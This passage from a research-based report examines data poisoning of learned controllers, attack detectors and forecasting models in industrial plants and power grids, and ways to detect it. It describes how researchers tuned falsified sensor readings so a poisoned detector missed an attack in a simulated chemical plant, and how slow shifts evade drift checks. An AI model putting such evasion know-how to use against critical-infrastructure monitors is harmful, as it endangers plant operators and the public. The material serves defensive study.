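where U and Y contain the stored commands and measurements. Because the process is linear, the same weights applied to the future parts give a possible series of commands and the response it would produce. The controller chooses the series that follows the target best within the safety limits, carries out the first few commands and then plans again.

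With clean, noise-free and sufficiently varied records, DeePC performs exactly as well as model predictive control, a standard method that makes the same kind of plan using a known model. With corrupted records in Y, it predicts the wrong response. Secure DeePC deals with this in four steps:

1. The controller starts with protected records only. It respects the limits on commands and protected measurements, but it cannot enforce limits on the exposed measurements because it has no reliable data for predicting them.
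2. While it runs, it adds a small random signal to each command and collects live readings from every sensor. The random signal ensures that the commands soon become varied enough to reveal how the process behaves.
3. From the live readings, it calculates how each exposed measurement depends on the most recent commands and protected measurements. In a linear process this relation is fixed, so the controller can apply it to the old protected records and work out what the exposed sensors must have shown during the original experiment.
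4. It replaces the exposed records with the rebuilt ones and returns to full control, with targets and limits for every measurement.

Comparing a rebuilt record with the stored one also shows where someone altered the data, and by how much. This is consistent with the impossibility result because the live readings are clean information from outside the stored dataset.

The method works only under fairly strict conditions. The process must be linear and free of noise, and the protected measurements must be enough to determine its full state. The window of recent data must contain at least as many steps as the process has state variables, and the original commands must have varied enough. Finally, a plan that respects all the limits must exist when the controller switches to the rebuilt records and at every later step.

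The process must also behave as it did during the original experiment. If engineers have replaced a pump since then, the live readings will reflect the new pump, and the old records will appear corrupted even if nobody tampered with them. Secure DeePC therefore cannot distinguish tampering from concept drift without a maintenance log.

### The pendulum simulation

Shinohara and colleagues tested the method on a simulated inverted pendulum, a rod that a moving cart must keep upright. Sensors measured the cart's position, the rod's angle and the cart's speed. The original record contained 120 samples taken a tenth of a second apart, and the adversary had altered the speed readings throughout. Each controller made 20 attempts from random starting positions.

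| Controller | Result |
|---|---|
| DeePC with all stored records | The pendulum diverged in all 20 trials |
| DeePC with protected records only | Followed its targets well but broke the speed limit |
| Secure DeePC | Broke the speed limit slightly at first, then followed its targets within all limits |

Using only protected records was therefore enough to keep the pendulum upright. Rebuilding the speed record also allowed the controller to keep the speed within its limit, but only after a short delay. In a plant where even a brief violation could cause damage, the operator would need an independent safety system during that delay.

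An operator with clean live readings could also discard the old records and collect new ones, but Secure DeePC needs less new data. Under the paper's conditions, rebuilding the pendulum's records takes at least 39 varied commands, or about four seconds, while a complete new record would take at least 67. The saving is trivial for a pendulum but could matter in a plant that takes a measurement every few minutes.

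The random signal in the simulation was at most one fifty-thousandth of the largest permitted command. A signal this small is enough only because the simulated sensors are perfect. In a real plant, sensor noise would probably hide its effect, so operators would have to disturb the process more to learn the same relation. Shinohara and colleagues acknowledge that exact reconstruction is generally impossible with noise and leave that case to future work.

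### When live measurements are false too

Secure DeePC assumes that every live measurement is clean. This assumption is reasonable if the intruder has reached only the data historian, but not if the intruder controls a sensor. In the water plant, where the level sensor is falsified, the controller would learn a false relation from the live readings and use it to rebuild a false record.

In *Online Poisoning Attacks Against Data-Driven Predictive Control*, Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2022) argue instead that live readings are more exposed than stored data, because engineers have time to validate stored data, while live readings arrive continuously and often go unchecked. An adversary can also interfere with a sensor's physical surroundings, which encryption does not prevent.

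Yu and colleagues altered the live measurements of a predictive controller closely related to DeePC and compared the effect with that of random noise of the same size. On a simulated quadrotor drone, the deliberate alterations increased path-following error more than ten times as much as the noise did. The adversary knew all the controller's settings, so this is close to a worst case. They suggest that designers could use such tests to choose settings that make the controller less sensitive to false data.

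Protecting stored records and protecting live sensors are therefore separate tasks, and a plant that uses data-driven control has to do both. Shinohara and colleagues leave the combination of false records and false live readings to future work.

### Controllers trained by trial and error

In reinforcement learning, a controller tries actions, receives a numerical reward for each result and gradually learns to choose the actions that bring the most reward over time. False rewards can train it to choose a harmful action, and false measurements can make it learn the wrong results for an action.

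Q-learning, one of the oldest methods, keeps a table of estimates Q(s, a), each of which is the long-term reward expected from taking action a in state s. After every action, it moves the estimate towards

r + γ · max Q(s′, a′),

where r is the reward just received, s′ is the next state, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. The number γ, between 0 and 1, determines how much future rewards count. Each estimate depends on the estimates for later states, so a false value can spread through the table.

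In *Robust Asynchronous Q-Learning under Reward and State Corruption via Batching*, Maity and Mitra (2026) tested this on a simulated problem with 100 states and 40 actions. Genuine rewards averaged at most 10, and corrupted rewards were minus one million. Ordinary Q-learning was highly vulnerable when only 0.1 to 1% of the data was corrupt. This is unsurprising, since even 0.1% corruption lowers the average recorded reward by about 1,000.

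Their robust version collects data in batches, limits extreme values before averaging, and updates the table only once per batch. If the adversary corrupts a share p of the rewards and a share q of the recorded next states, the lasting error grows no faster than the larger of

√p / (1 − γ) and q / (1 − γ)².

The size of the false values does not appear in either expression, so an adversary gains nothing by making them more extreme. The guarantee weakens quickly as the controller plans further ahead. Dividing by 1 − γ and by its square multiplies the error by 2 and 4 when γ = 0.5, as in the simulations, and by 100 and 10,000 when γ = 0.99.

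The guarantee offers little protection against slow poisoning. It assumes that the adversary can corrupt only a random selection of records, and the proof holds only if fewer than about one reward in twelve is false. A slow poisoner who shifts every reading slightly corrupts all of them. An adversary who could choose when to corrupt records might also concentrate on situations that the controller rarely meets, where it has few uncorrupted records. Maity and Mitra also restrict their analysis to problems small enough to represent in a table, which excludes most controllers that use neural networks.

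Trying out actions on a real machine can be dangerous, so engineers often use offline reinforcement learning, which trains only on stored records. A controller trained this way cannot check whether a record is false by trying the action itself. *COPA* (2022) introduced the first guarantees against poisoning for offline reinforcement learning in general. It cites a proof that offline reinforcement learning is harder to protect than online, at least for a simplified linear class of problems. *Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still described most of the guarantees against general data corruption as theoretical analyses of simplified cases.

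Practical methods can reduce the damage but offer no guarantee. *Conservative Offline Robot Policy Learning via Posterior-Transition Reweighting* (2026) trains robot controllers on stored recordings and gives less weight to actions whose recorded consequences do not clearly fit them. The table shows how many percentage points of performance the robots lost on the LIBERO and RoboCasa benchmarks when the training data was corrupt.

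| Corruption | LIBERO, ordinary training | LIBERO, reweighted | RoboCasa, ordinary training | RoboCasa, reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recordings cut short | 6.7 | 3.8 | 10.0 | 5.2 |
| Wrong labels | 3.5 | 1.6 | 5.6 | 3.0 |
| Combined corruption | 12.9 | 6.8 | 17.8 | 9.8 |

Reweighting roughly halved the loss in every case. But these faults are the kind that careless record-keeping produces, and the method finds them because the recorded actions and consequences no longer match. An adversary could evade the method by altering both consistently.

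### From linear systems to real plants

Most of the proofs about control data concern linear processes, but no real plant is exactly linear. Water drains faster from a full tank than from a nearly empty tank, valves cannot open beyond their limits, and pumps wear out. Engineers often treat a plant as linear near its usual operating point, where the approximation can be good.

The impossibility result extends to real plants. No test can certify a file even when the operator knows that the process is linear and free of noise, and allowing for noise and nonlinear behaviour only adds to the processes that could have produced the file. More knowledge of the particular plant does help the operator.

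Secure DeePC's guarantee does not easily extend to nonlinear processes, because its reconstruction depends on a fixed linear relation between the sensors. The simulated pendulum followed a linearised model, so the test did not show how the method performs on a nonlinear process. If a plant moves between very different operating points, a relation learned at one could reconstruct the records from another incorrectly.

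Nonlinear behaviour does not protect a plant from corrupted data either. In *Data-Driven Control and Data-Poisoning attacks in Buildings*, Russo, Molinari and Proutiere (2021) designed a controller for a validated, nonlinear digital replica of a building at a Stockholm university. Subtle changes to the data significantly worsened the controller's performance. Yu and colleagues found the nonlinear quadrotor more sensitive to false measurements than a linear system of weights and springs. Both results come from simulations. The proof by Digge and colleagues that every controller fails applies only to linear processes.

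Each experiment on stored control data also involves a single corrupted record and a single controller design. A plant that redesigned its controller every month would collect each new record while running the controller learned from the previous one. If that controller held the process very steady, the new record would vary little, making it harder to learn how the process responds. Errors could therefore build up from one design to the next, or a badly behaved controller could expose the corruption early. Experiments with a single design cannot show which is more likely.

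## How does a wrong learned decision become a physical effect?

Unlike the controllers just described, most learned security models do not act on the process directly. A detector that has learned to accept a false tank level does not itself open a valve or stop a pump, so something else has to happen before the tank overflows. How easily that happens depends largely on whether the model advises a person or acts by itself.

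### Models that advise and models that act

An advisory model gives an operator an alarm, a score or a forecast, and the operator decides what to do. That leaves time to compare the output with other instruments or to send someone to look at the tank. A model that acts passes its output straight to equipment. It may block a network connection, stop a machine or change a set point (the target value a controller is set to hold). Its mistakes take effect before anyone reviews them. This can also happen with an advisory model, because an operator who approves a computed schedule every 15 minutes, and has never known it to be wrong, may stop checking it.

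When a poisoned detector only advises, the damage comes from a separate attack, such as the false level reading that makes the tank overflow, and the missed alarm removes a chance to stop it. How much the missed alarm matters depends on who or what else might notice the attack. SANS (2026), a company that sells cybersecurity training, surveyed 696 industrial security practitioners about incidents in their control systems. *Could The Plant Run By Hand After A Cyberattack?* (Hinton, 2026) reports that dedicated detection platforms found 38% of the incidents, tools at the perimeter of the IT network found 31%, and human operators noticed 20%. The figures do not separate platforms that learn from those that follow fixed rules, but they suggest that few plants could count on their operators to notice what a poisoned detector missed.

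Some intruders also stay hidden long enough for slow poisoning. According to figures in *State of ICS/OT Security 2025* (Christopher, 2025), about 17% of the incidents in the previous year's survey took a month or more to detect. A model retrained weekly would be retrained at least four times in a month. The 17% comes from a small sample, because only 22% of that survey's 330 respondents reported an incident.

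### A missed alarm in a simulated chemical plant

Recorded data could not show whether a missed alarm leads to a physical effect, so Kravchik and colleagues extended their poisoning experiments to the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant that is a standard benchmark in control engineering. The plant turns four gases into two liquid products. It has 41 measurements and 12 adjustable variables, most of them valve positions, and 20 ordinary controllers keep the process steady. The plant shuts down if the pressure, level or temperature in the reactor, or the level in either of two later vessels, leaves its safe range.

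A physical testbed would have been more realistic, but the researchers needed hundreds or thousands of runs, which would have been very expensive. Attacks on real equipment could also have caused high pressure, overheating or an overflow.

The intruder again knew everything about the plant and the detector, could falsify one sensor, and wanted to force a costly shutdown without giving the operators early warning. This was difficult even in a simulation. The controllers compensated for small and medium false readings, and the plant stayed within its limits. Controllers for this benchmark have to handle 20 standard disturbances, including the loss of a raw material, and a moderately false reading acts like another disturbance. Large false readings tripped the safety limits at once, which stopped the plant abruptly and revealed the tampering. Only a narrow range in between was useful to the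 intruder, and even there, whether a false reading caused a shutdown depended on the state of the plant at that moment.

The plant also reacted to the poisoning itself. Each false reading caused a controller to move a valve, which changed other measurements. At first these changes set off the detector. The researchers solved this by studying the plant's responses in advance, using between 518 and 19,537 test cases for each scenario. An intruder could not run thousands of tests on a working plant, but might be able to run them on the operator's simulation if it were poorly protected.

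In the end, all four scenarios succeeded, after between 4 and 11 corrupted samples.

| Scenario | Alerts without poisoning | Alerts after poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 276 | None |
| 2 | 349 | Only immediately before the shutdown |
| 3 | 73 | None |
| 4 | 133 | None |

In the second scenario, the unpoisoned detector raised an alarm as soon as the false readings began. The poisoned detector raised none until the false readings had ended, nearly three hours later. The simulation included no operators, so it is unknown whether they would have made good use of the earlier warning.

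The physical effect in every scenario was a shutdown triggered by the safety limits, and no simulated vessel burst or overflowed. The result is therefore evidence that poisoning can help to interrupt production, but only weak evidence that it can help to cause an accident. As in the SWaT experiments, the detector modelled only a few signals at a time (here three or four of 53), which probably made it easier to poison.

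### False alarms that trigger an action

If a model is allowed to act on its alarms, a false alarm can cause harm without a second attack. Security researchers met this problem in systems that defended networks against worms, which are programs that spread from computer to computer. To keep up with new worms, these systems collected suspicious traffic, automatically extracted the patterns it had in common, and used those patterns, called signatures, to block any traffic that matched. In 2006 Simon Chung and Aloysius Mok described what they called an "allergy attack", in which an adversary sends suspicious traffic that shares features with legitimate requests. The system then generates a signature that blocks the legitimate requests too.

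Testing each new signature against a stored sample of normal traffic before using it protects only the kinds of traffic in the sample. In a second paper in 2007, Chung and Mok argued that such a test is not enough for the varied and changing traffic of real websites.

Blocking has more serious consequences in a plant than on a website. If a filter wrongly blocks messages between a controller and a pump, the pump stays in its last state or goes to whatever state its designers chose for a lost connection. If a detector can stop a machine, each false alarm causes lost production. An operator who lets a learned model block messages or stop machines therefore has to consider what an adversary could achieve by making it act when nothing is wrong, as well as by making it miss attacks.

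Even where people stay in charge, false alarms can lead them to ignore or disable the detector. A detector that makes one decision a minute makes about 10,000 a week. A false-alarm rate of 0.1% would produce about ten false alarms a week, and a rate of 1% about a hundred, in a plant that may go years without a real attack. Operators who face a hundred false alarms a week will probably ask for a looser detection threshold, which also makes poisoning easier. An adversary who could provoke false alarms could therefore get the detector weakened without corrupting what it had learned.

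### Forecasts that become generator schedules

An electric utility has to decide a day ahead which power stations to start, because many of them take hours to warm up. It bases this decision on a forecast of demand. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities of Load Forecasting Through Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Tan and Zhang, 2019) models the effect of a wrong forecast in two stages. In the first, the utility schedules enough generation to meet the forecast demand for each hour at the lowest cost. In the second, on the day, it adjusts the output of the scheduled stations to the actual demand. If they cannot produce enough, it has to disconnect some customers (load shedding).

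Suppose a utility forecasts demand of 900 megawatts and schedules stations that can produce at most 950. If demand reaches 1,000 megawatts, customers using a total of 50 megawatts lose their supply. If the forecast is too high, the utility starts stations it does not need, and the harm is mainly financial.

The study altered the inputs of a trained forecasting model, which is evasion, and so did *Cyber Resilience Assessment of Unbalanced Distribution System Restoration* (2025). That paper covers the period after a blackout, when operators reconnect customers according to a plan based on forecast demand. Utilities get weather data from outside sources, and false data can produce a plan that the network cannot carry out under the actual load, so the restoration fails. Poisoning the model would affect the grid in the same way, but it would affect every forecast until someone retrained the model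 on sound data, whereas evasion spoils one forecast at a time.

Forecasting models can also be poisoned. *Data Poisoning* (Agah, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2024) reviews a study in which Liang and colleagues altered past records of demand, temperature or both. The forecasts were vulnerable in all three cases, even with tools in place to detect the changes.

A later experiment measured what poisoning did to the schedule itself. Every 15 minutes or so, grid operators solve a problem known as optimal power flow. They choose the output Pᵢ of each generator to minimise the total cost,

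C₁(P₁) + C₂(P₂) + … ,

while supply balances demand at every point of the network and no generator or power line exceeds its limits. Conventional software solves this reliably but slowly, so researchers train neural networks to go straight from demand to a schedule. Agah, Li and Mohammadi (2025), in *Impact of Data Poisoning Attacks on Feasibility and Optimality*, corrupted the demand figures in the training data of three such tools, for a standard test network with 200 connection points.

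The tools differ in how they treat the limits. The penalty method penalizes violations during training but does not prevent them afterwards. DC3 corrects the network's answer in a series of small steps. LOOP-LC passes the answer through a fixed calculation that always returns a schedule within the limits. In the table, the cost error is the average gap from the best possible cost, and the violation is the average distance from the nearest permitted schedule. The paper gives no unit for the violation.

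| Tool | Cost error, clean | Cost error, poisoned | Violation, clean | Violation, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty method | 11% | 220% | 0.06 | 30 |
| DC3 | 1.7% | 277% | 0.10 | 33 |
| LOOP-LC | 3.8% | 11% | 0 | 0 |

DC3 was the most accurate tool on clean data but the least accurate after poisoning, because it makes too few corrections to repair a very bad answer. LOOP-LC never broke a limit, because the corrupted network could influence only which permitted schedule it chose. Its cost error nearly tripled, but was still about as low as the penalty method's had been on clean data.

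These effects were computed, and Agah and colleagues did not simulate how generators, lines or operators would respond to an unworkable schedule, though they mention damaged lines and blackouts as possible consequences. The corruption was also severe, since it could change each demand figure by up to 75%, and the adversary knew the training data and roughly how the networks were built. A utility that compared the file with its own meter records should notice a difference of that size, although the team considered such changes hard to spot because most values in their scaled dataset were very small. The experiment is better evidence about the relative strength of the three designs than about what an intruder could do to a grid.

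Other studies of poisoning in power systems examine only its statistical effect on the detector. *Robust Electricity Theft Detection against Data Poisoning Attacks in Smart Grids* (Takiddin, Ismail and colleagues, 2021) examines how false training labels affect the performance of electricity-theft detectors, which look for customers whose reported consumption is suspiciously low. The immediate consequence of a wrong answer is lost revenue or an unjustified inspection, and the supply of electricity continues as before.

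### When the changed process supplies the next training data

The process responds to a wrong action, sensors record the response, and the next model trains on that record. The new readings may be accurate, in which case a check for falsified data will find nothing wrong with them, even though an earlier error changed the process they describe.

Suppose a town's evening demand is always 1,000 megawatts, but a poisoned model forecasts 900. If the utility schedules only 900 megawatts of generation, it has to shed load by disconnecting customers who would have used the other 100. The meters then record a consumption of 900, and a model retrained on the latest record will forecast 900 again, so the shortage continues even if the adversary has stopped poisoning the data.

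The outcome changes if the utility always schedules a reserve, say a fraction m above the forecast. The meters then record

the smaller of actual demand and (1 + m) × forecast.

With a 5% reserve, the recorded evening peak is 945 megawatts after the first forecast, 992 after the second and the full 1,000 after the third. The error corrects itself because the reserve allows a little more of the hidden demand to be met and recorded each time. A utility can correct it faster by adding an estimate of the disconnected demand to its records before retraining.

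An overestimate does not last in the same way. If the model forecasts 1,100 megawatts, customers still use 1,000, the meters record 1,000, and the next model learns the right figure. An error lasts when the action it causes hides the evidence against it. Automatic blocking also hides this evidence, because a filter that blocks a harmless type of message never records what would have happened if the message had gone through.

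In the chemical plant, the feedback helped the defender by spreading the effects of each false reading to sensors that the intruder did not control, but it also left the plant more fragile. In one scenario, Kravchik and colleagues repeated the same kind of false reading at 15 different moments, first in an undisturbed plant and then after four rounds of poisoning. The poisoned plant shut down more often at every size of false reading, and smaller ones were enough to stop it. An intruder who poisons a live process may therefore cause a shutdown too early and attract an investigation. When a plant stops without an obvious mechanical cause, engineers have reason to examine the recent training data as well as the equipment.

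### Safety systems and limits on commands

The simulated plant shut down because its safety limits did not depend on the poisoned detector. Many real plants have a separate safety system for the same purpose, with its own sensor, its own valve or switch, and simple fixed logic. Slow poisoning cannot move this system's limits because no part of it learns.

The safety system's sensors must also be independent of the controller's. If both systems in the water plant used the same level gauge, both would receive the false reading, and neither would stop the tank from overflowing. In the Tennessee Eastman scenarios, the limit that stopped the plant was always on a different measurement from the one the intruder falsified, so the false reading did not prevent the shutdown.

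Engineers normally look for such shared weaknesses in safety reviews, where they ask what would happen if each part of a plant failed. An intruder can produce combinations of failures that rarely occur by accident, such as a gauge that gives false readings and a detector that accepts them. According to Christopher, only 23% of respondents to the 2025 SANS survey said their resilience planning brought cyber risks to control systems into these reviews.

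Hard limits on commands are a simpler barrier, and they work for learned controllers as well as schedules. The badly designed controller in the previous section made the tank level swing further from its target at every step. Each unit of valve movement changed the level by half a centimetre. If the valve can move at most 20 units either way from its normal position, one step cannot change the level by more than 10 centimetres. The level then settles into a steady oscillation of 10 centimetres from top to bottom. The limit prevents an overflow, but the controller is still faulty, and the constant movement will wear out the valve.

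A fixed limit also cannot block a permitted command given at the wrong time. Opening an inlet valve halfway is normal when a tank is low but dangerous when it is full. For the limit to depend on the level, the program that enforces it needs a trustworthy reading, which again requires a sensor the intruder does not control. Similarly, LOOP-LC's guarantee depends on the accuracy of the line capacities and demand figures it receives when it computes a schedule.

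### Running the plant by hand

The last barrier is to switch off the automatic system and let people run the process, but a widely repeated figure suggests that few plants could do this for long. *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, published on 17 November 2026 by the OT Cyber Coalition, a US industry group, states that only 15% of respondents to a SANS survey could fully sustain manual operation beyond 48 hours (reported by The IT Nerd, 2026, in *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure*).

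The figure comes from the 2026 survey that SANS had published a week earlier. The survey asked practitioners whether their critical processes could keep producing safely in manual mode, without the central control system, for more than 48 hours (Zorz, 2026, *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack*).

| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Fully capable | 15% |
| Partially capable | 34% |
| Did not know | 40% |
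| Remaining answers | 11% |

Nearly half of the respondents claimed at least partial capability, and the largest group, 40%, did not know, so the survey does not show that 85% of plants would have to stop within two days. The answers are also self-assessments, and seven vendors, several of which sell monitoring tools for industrial networks, sponsored the survey. The 40% may be the most informative figure, since a plant that had recently practised running by hand would know the answer.

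Senior security executives were much more confident. In a separate, smaller SANS survey, all expected production to continue if attackers fully compromised the company's office network, and 62% expected to rely temporarily on manual controls. Hinton cautions that the two surveys asked different questions and that SANS does not say how many executives replied. In 2023, SANS reported that 56% of organisations had a documented and practised plan for running in a reduced or manual capacity during an incident. That figure would include plans to run at reduced capacity for a few hours, which would not count towards the 15%.

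A plant can often respond to slow poisoning without switching to full manual operation. If the corrupted model is an attack detector or a forecasting tool, operators can disconnect it and keep running the plant on its ordinary controllers, with less warning of attacks or a less efficient schedule. Manual operation becomes necessary when the learned model is itself the controller and no older controller is available, or when nobody can trust the sensors. If the sensors can't be trusted, operators also need another way to take readings. An operator who fills a tank by hand while watching a falsified gauge will make the same mistake as the controller, unless there is another way to see the water level, such as a glass tube on the side of the tank.

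The people who work at the plant have that kind of knowledge, but perhaps only a few of them do. In the 2026 survey, 68% of practitioners said that losing one or two experienced employees would delay their incident response or put it at severe risk. Yet Zorz reports that, according to the executives, only 58% of incident exercises require plant managers and frontline operators to take part, while 83% require the office IT security team.

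## Can slow corruption be told apart from ordinary change?

Disconnecting a poisoned model helps only if someone has noticed the poisoning, and the records alone may not reveal it. For example, a pump wearing out and an intruder falsifying the gauge can both make the recorded level of a water tank fall by half a centimetre a week. Shinohara and colleagues proved that a similar ambiguity affects any stored control data that an intruder could have altered. A defender therefore has to compare the data with something the intruder could not change, such as an old model, a trusted set of test records, the physics of the tank or a maintenance log.

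### What a drift alarm measures

*Concept drift mitigation through community and spectral graph analysis* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of change. In data drift, familiar behaviour becomes more or less frequent, as when a dry summer keeps a tank low for longer. The paper uses "concept drift" only for a change in the behaviour itself. For example, after engineers fit a wider drain valve, the tank's level may normally fall at a rate that used to indicate a leak. The overall distribution of the data can stay the same during concept drift, so a monitor that tracks only averages and frequencies may miss it. Poisoning can imitate either kind of change.

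Most drift detectors measure how far the data or the model's error rate has moved. Korycki and Krawczyk (2020), in *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining*, point out that these tools do not examine the content of new records, so they cannot tell a real change from an attack. A false alarm can do harm because many systems respond to drift by learning from the latest data, which may be poisoned.

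A recent experiment shows that drift alarms can fail to reveal a corrupted model. Nwokoye, El-Khatib and Yang (2026), in *Online AutoML*, corrupted the training data of five continuously updated classifiers for traffic from internet-connected devices, either by changing labels or by adding random noise. They then ran drift detectors on the classifiers' output. One classifier, a simple decision tree, had 94% accuracy on clean data and set off 13 alarms. When they changed every training label, its accuracy fell to 6% but it set off only 10 alarms, so an operator who counted alarms would have thought the corrupted model slightly healthier than the clean one. The 94% overstates the tree's skill, since its scores match those of a program that gives every record the most common label.

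Nwokoye and colleagues also checked whether alarms coincided with altered samples. Only one of 24 alarms did in one test with noise in 40% of the training samples, and none did in the tests with changed labels. These figures are hard to interpret because about ten of the 24 should have matched by chance if the alarms and the altered samples came from the same stretch of data. The alarm counts are more reliable, and they varied so much between classifiers that neither an alarm nor its absence is good evidence of whether the data was poisoned.

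### Comparing with the last version or with a fixed one

Suppose an operator retrains a detector every week and rejects any new version whose average tank level differs from the previous version's by more than one standard deviation, a measure of how widely normal readings vary. An intruder shifts the average by 0.05 standard deviations at each retraining. The reference model in the last column is a trusted earlier version that the operator keeps unchanged.

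| Retraining | Shift from the previous version | Shift from the reference model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 5.00 |

The weekly check never rejects a version, even though the average moves by five standard deviations over 100 weeks. Measured against the reference model, the same shift reaches the limit after 20 weeks.

Drift detectors nevertheless commonly compare neighbouring batches of data. One that Berruz Chungata and colleagues tested on malware sorts the files from two consecutive batches into clusters and scores how clearly the clusters separate. It reports drift when that score changes by more than a set amount from one pair of batches to the next. This suits malware that changes abruptly, but a change spread over many batches might never shift the score enough to be reported.

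An operator can check an averaging detector by measuring how far its average has moved from the reference. Two neural networks can behave alike even when their parameters differ, so the operator can instead give the current and reference networks the same trusted records and compare their scores.

Comparing the models' error scores is better than comparing only their decisions. Suppose the reference model's error on a simulated false tank level is 0.35 and the current model's is 0.21. With a detection threshold of 0.2, both raise an alarm, so a test that counts alarms finds no difference, even though the margin above the threshold has fallen from 0.15 to 0.01. Something similar happened to the convolutional network that Kravchik and colleagues poisoned, which still detected the attack although its errors had shrunk.

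Such a comparison covers only the situations in the trusted records. If none of them resembles a full tank reporting a low level, the current model may have learned to accept that reading without the operator finding out. The reference must also be clean, because if an intruder was already falsifying readings when the operator chose it, those false readings are part of the standard.

### How slow is too slow to notice?

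Comparing new data with a clean, fixed reference can still miss small shifts. Hong (2026), in *The Boiling Frog Threshold*, measured how large a shift could go undetected on four simulated walking robots. Each robot had a model that predicted its next sensor readings. Hong recorded the prediction errors for 300 steps, then added a steadily growing error to the speed readings for the remaining 700 steps and checked whether an alarm followed. The experiment simulated sensor drift without retraining the model, so it tests only the comparison with a fixed reference.

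Detection rose from almost never to almost always over a narrow range of drift rates. For one robot, this threshold rate varied more than tenfold with the alarm settings. A larger and more accurate prediction model made almost no difference, because the main alarm rule measured errors relative to their normal variation, which shrank along with the errors. The threshold also depends partly on the length of the test, since a drift that keeps growing would eventually pass any fixed limit. But an intruder whose target is close enough can stop before then.

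Another robot, which hops on one leg, often fell before any alarm went off. At one moderate drift rate, it fell after 25 steps on average, while the alarm rules needed about 50 steps of data. This is an extreme case, because the robot was unstable to begin with and fell in about half of the runs even with almost no drift. Still, it shows that a monitor has to detect a fault before the process can no longer tolerate it.

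Hong also reports that no alarm rule detected a periodic error, which rose and fell like a seasonal pattern, and calls this a fundamental limit. But the comparison was uneven, because at the same setting the steadily growing error grew to as much as 700 times the periodic error's peak. Periodic errors of comparable size might well have caused alarms.

### Adding up small deviations

A limit on single measurements ignores everything below it, even if the deviation persists for months. Factories have long dealt with this problem by keeping a running total, the cumulative sum, and ISO's *Control charts* (2021) is an international standard for setting one up. At each retraining t, the operator calculates

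S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + x_t − k)

and raises an alarm when S_t exceeds h. Here x_t is the distance of the new version from the reference model, in standard deviations, and S_t is the running total, which starts at zero. The allowance k is the deviation that the operator is willing to ignore. A larger deviation adds its excess over k to the total, and a smaller one reduces the total, though never below zero. To catch shifts in the opposite direction, the operator keeps another total with the sign of x_t reversed.

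With k = 0.25 and h = 1, the intruder who moves the model by 0.05 per retraining produces this series:

| Retraining | x_t | x_t − k | S_t |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 7 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| 8 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| 9 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 11 | 0.55 | 0.30 | 1.05 |

The alarm comes at the 11th retraining instead of the 20th. It would never come if the operator measured x_t from the previous version, because each step of 0.05 is smaller than k and the total would stay at zero. A cumulative sum therefore still needs a fixed reference. It also misses an intruder who moves the model by 0.2 standard deviations and stops there, because that shift is smaller than k.

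Real measurements are noisy, so the choice of k and h is a compromise between fast detection and few false alarms. The textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* gives the average number of measurements before an alarm when random noise has a standard deviation of 1. The top two rows below come from that chapter, and the others from a standard approximation.

| Alarm rule | Between false alarms | To find a shift of 0.5 | To find a shift of 1 |
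|---|---|---|---|
| Any single measurement beyond 3 | 370 | 155 | 44 |
| Cumulative sum, k = 0.5, h = 5 | 465 | 38 | 10 |
| Cumulative sum, k = 0.5, h = 4 | about 170 | about 27 | about 8 |
| Cumulative sum, k = 0.25, h = 5 | about 70 | about 17 | about 7 |

The cumulative sum with k = 0.5 and h = 5 detects a shift of one standard deviation about four times as fast as the single-measurement rule, with fewer false alarms. With one measurement a week, it would detect such a shift in ten weeks and raise a false alarm about every nine years. Lowering k or h speeds up detection, but lowering k to 0.25 while keeping h at 5 would cause a false alarm about every 16 months.

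The usual advice is to set k to half the shift that matters and then choose h for a tolerable rate of false alarms. The single-measurement rule detects sudden shifts of three standard deviations or more slightly faster, so people often use both together, according to the chapter. After a repair or restart, an operator can start the total at h/2 instead of zero. With k = 0.5 and h = 5, this cuts the average delay for a one-deviation shift from 10.4 measurements to 6.4 and shortens the interval between false alarms only from 465 to 430.

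These averages assume a sudden, lasting shift and independent measurements. Slow poisoning takes longer to detect because the shift starts small. In plant data, a high reading is also often followed by another, so false alarms will be more frequent than the table shows.

*Change Point Models for Real-time Cyber Attack Detection in Connected Vehicle Environment* (2020) uses cumulative sums to find attacks in messages between vehicles. After each alarm, its algorithm estimates a new average and continues from there, which makes sense for finding several changes in one stream. But if a plant did this automatically, each alarm would make the intruder's shifted values the new baseline.

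### Testing a batch before accepting it

Before accepting a new batch of data, an operator can also train one version of the model with it and one without it, then compare their accuracy on trusted test records. Nelson's spam defence worked this way. It stopped the broad attack but mostly missed the one aimed at a single expected email.

Suppose each poisoned batch causes two extra mistakes on a test set of 1,000 records. Ordinary retraining could easily have the same effect, so the operator has no reason to reject any one batch. After 20 batches, however, the model makes 40 more mistakes than the original did, which is hard to overlook. The operator therefore needs to compare each retrained model with the original as well as with the current one, and could also apply a cumulative sum to the number of extra mistakes.

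The test records need correct labels from a source that the new data cannot influence, which rules out the model under test. *ADAPT* (2025), which describes a malware detection method that labels new files itself, warns that poisoned files could cause the method to reinforce its own wrong predictions. A plant may also have no records of real attacks. Engineers can add simulated ones, but the test will then cover only the attacks they thought of.

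Comparing each new record with trusted data takes less computation, because it requires no retraining. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2019), in *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning*, studied filters that do this for classifiers that update after every record. The operator calculates the average of each class from a clean starting set and discards any later record that lies too far from its class average. The adversary may know the filter but cannot change it.

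Filtering against the original average limits how far poisoning can move the averaging detector with radius r. If every accepted record lies within r of that average, the average of those records does too, so the detector can never move more than one radius, however long the poisoning continues. If the filter moves with the model instead, an adversary who supplies all the data faces no such limit.

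Wang and colleagues found that a tight filter could stop the adversary from ever reaching its target, while a loose one allowed rapid poisoning. Capping the size of each record always gave weak protection. The filter that protected best overall measured distance only along the line joining the two class averages, the direction that matters most for telling the classes apart. In their experiments, filters were highly effective when the classes were well separated and much less so when the classification was difficult. A fixed filter also discards legitimate new behaviour, which is just as far from the old average as poison is.

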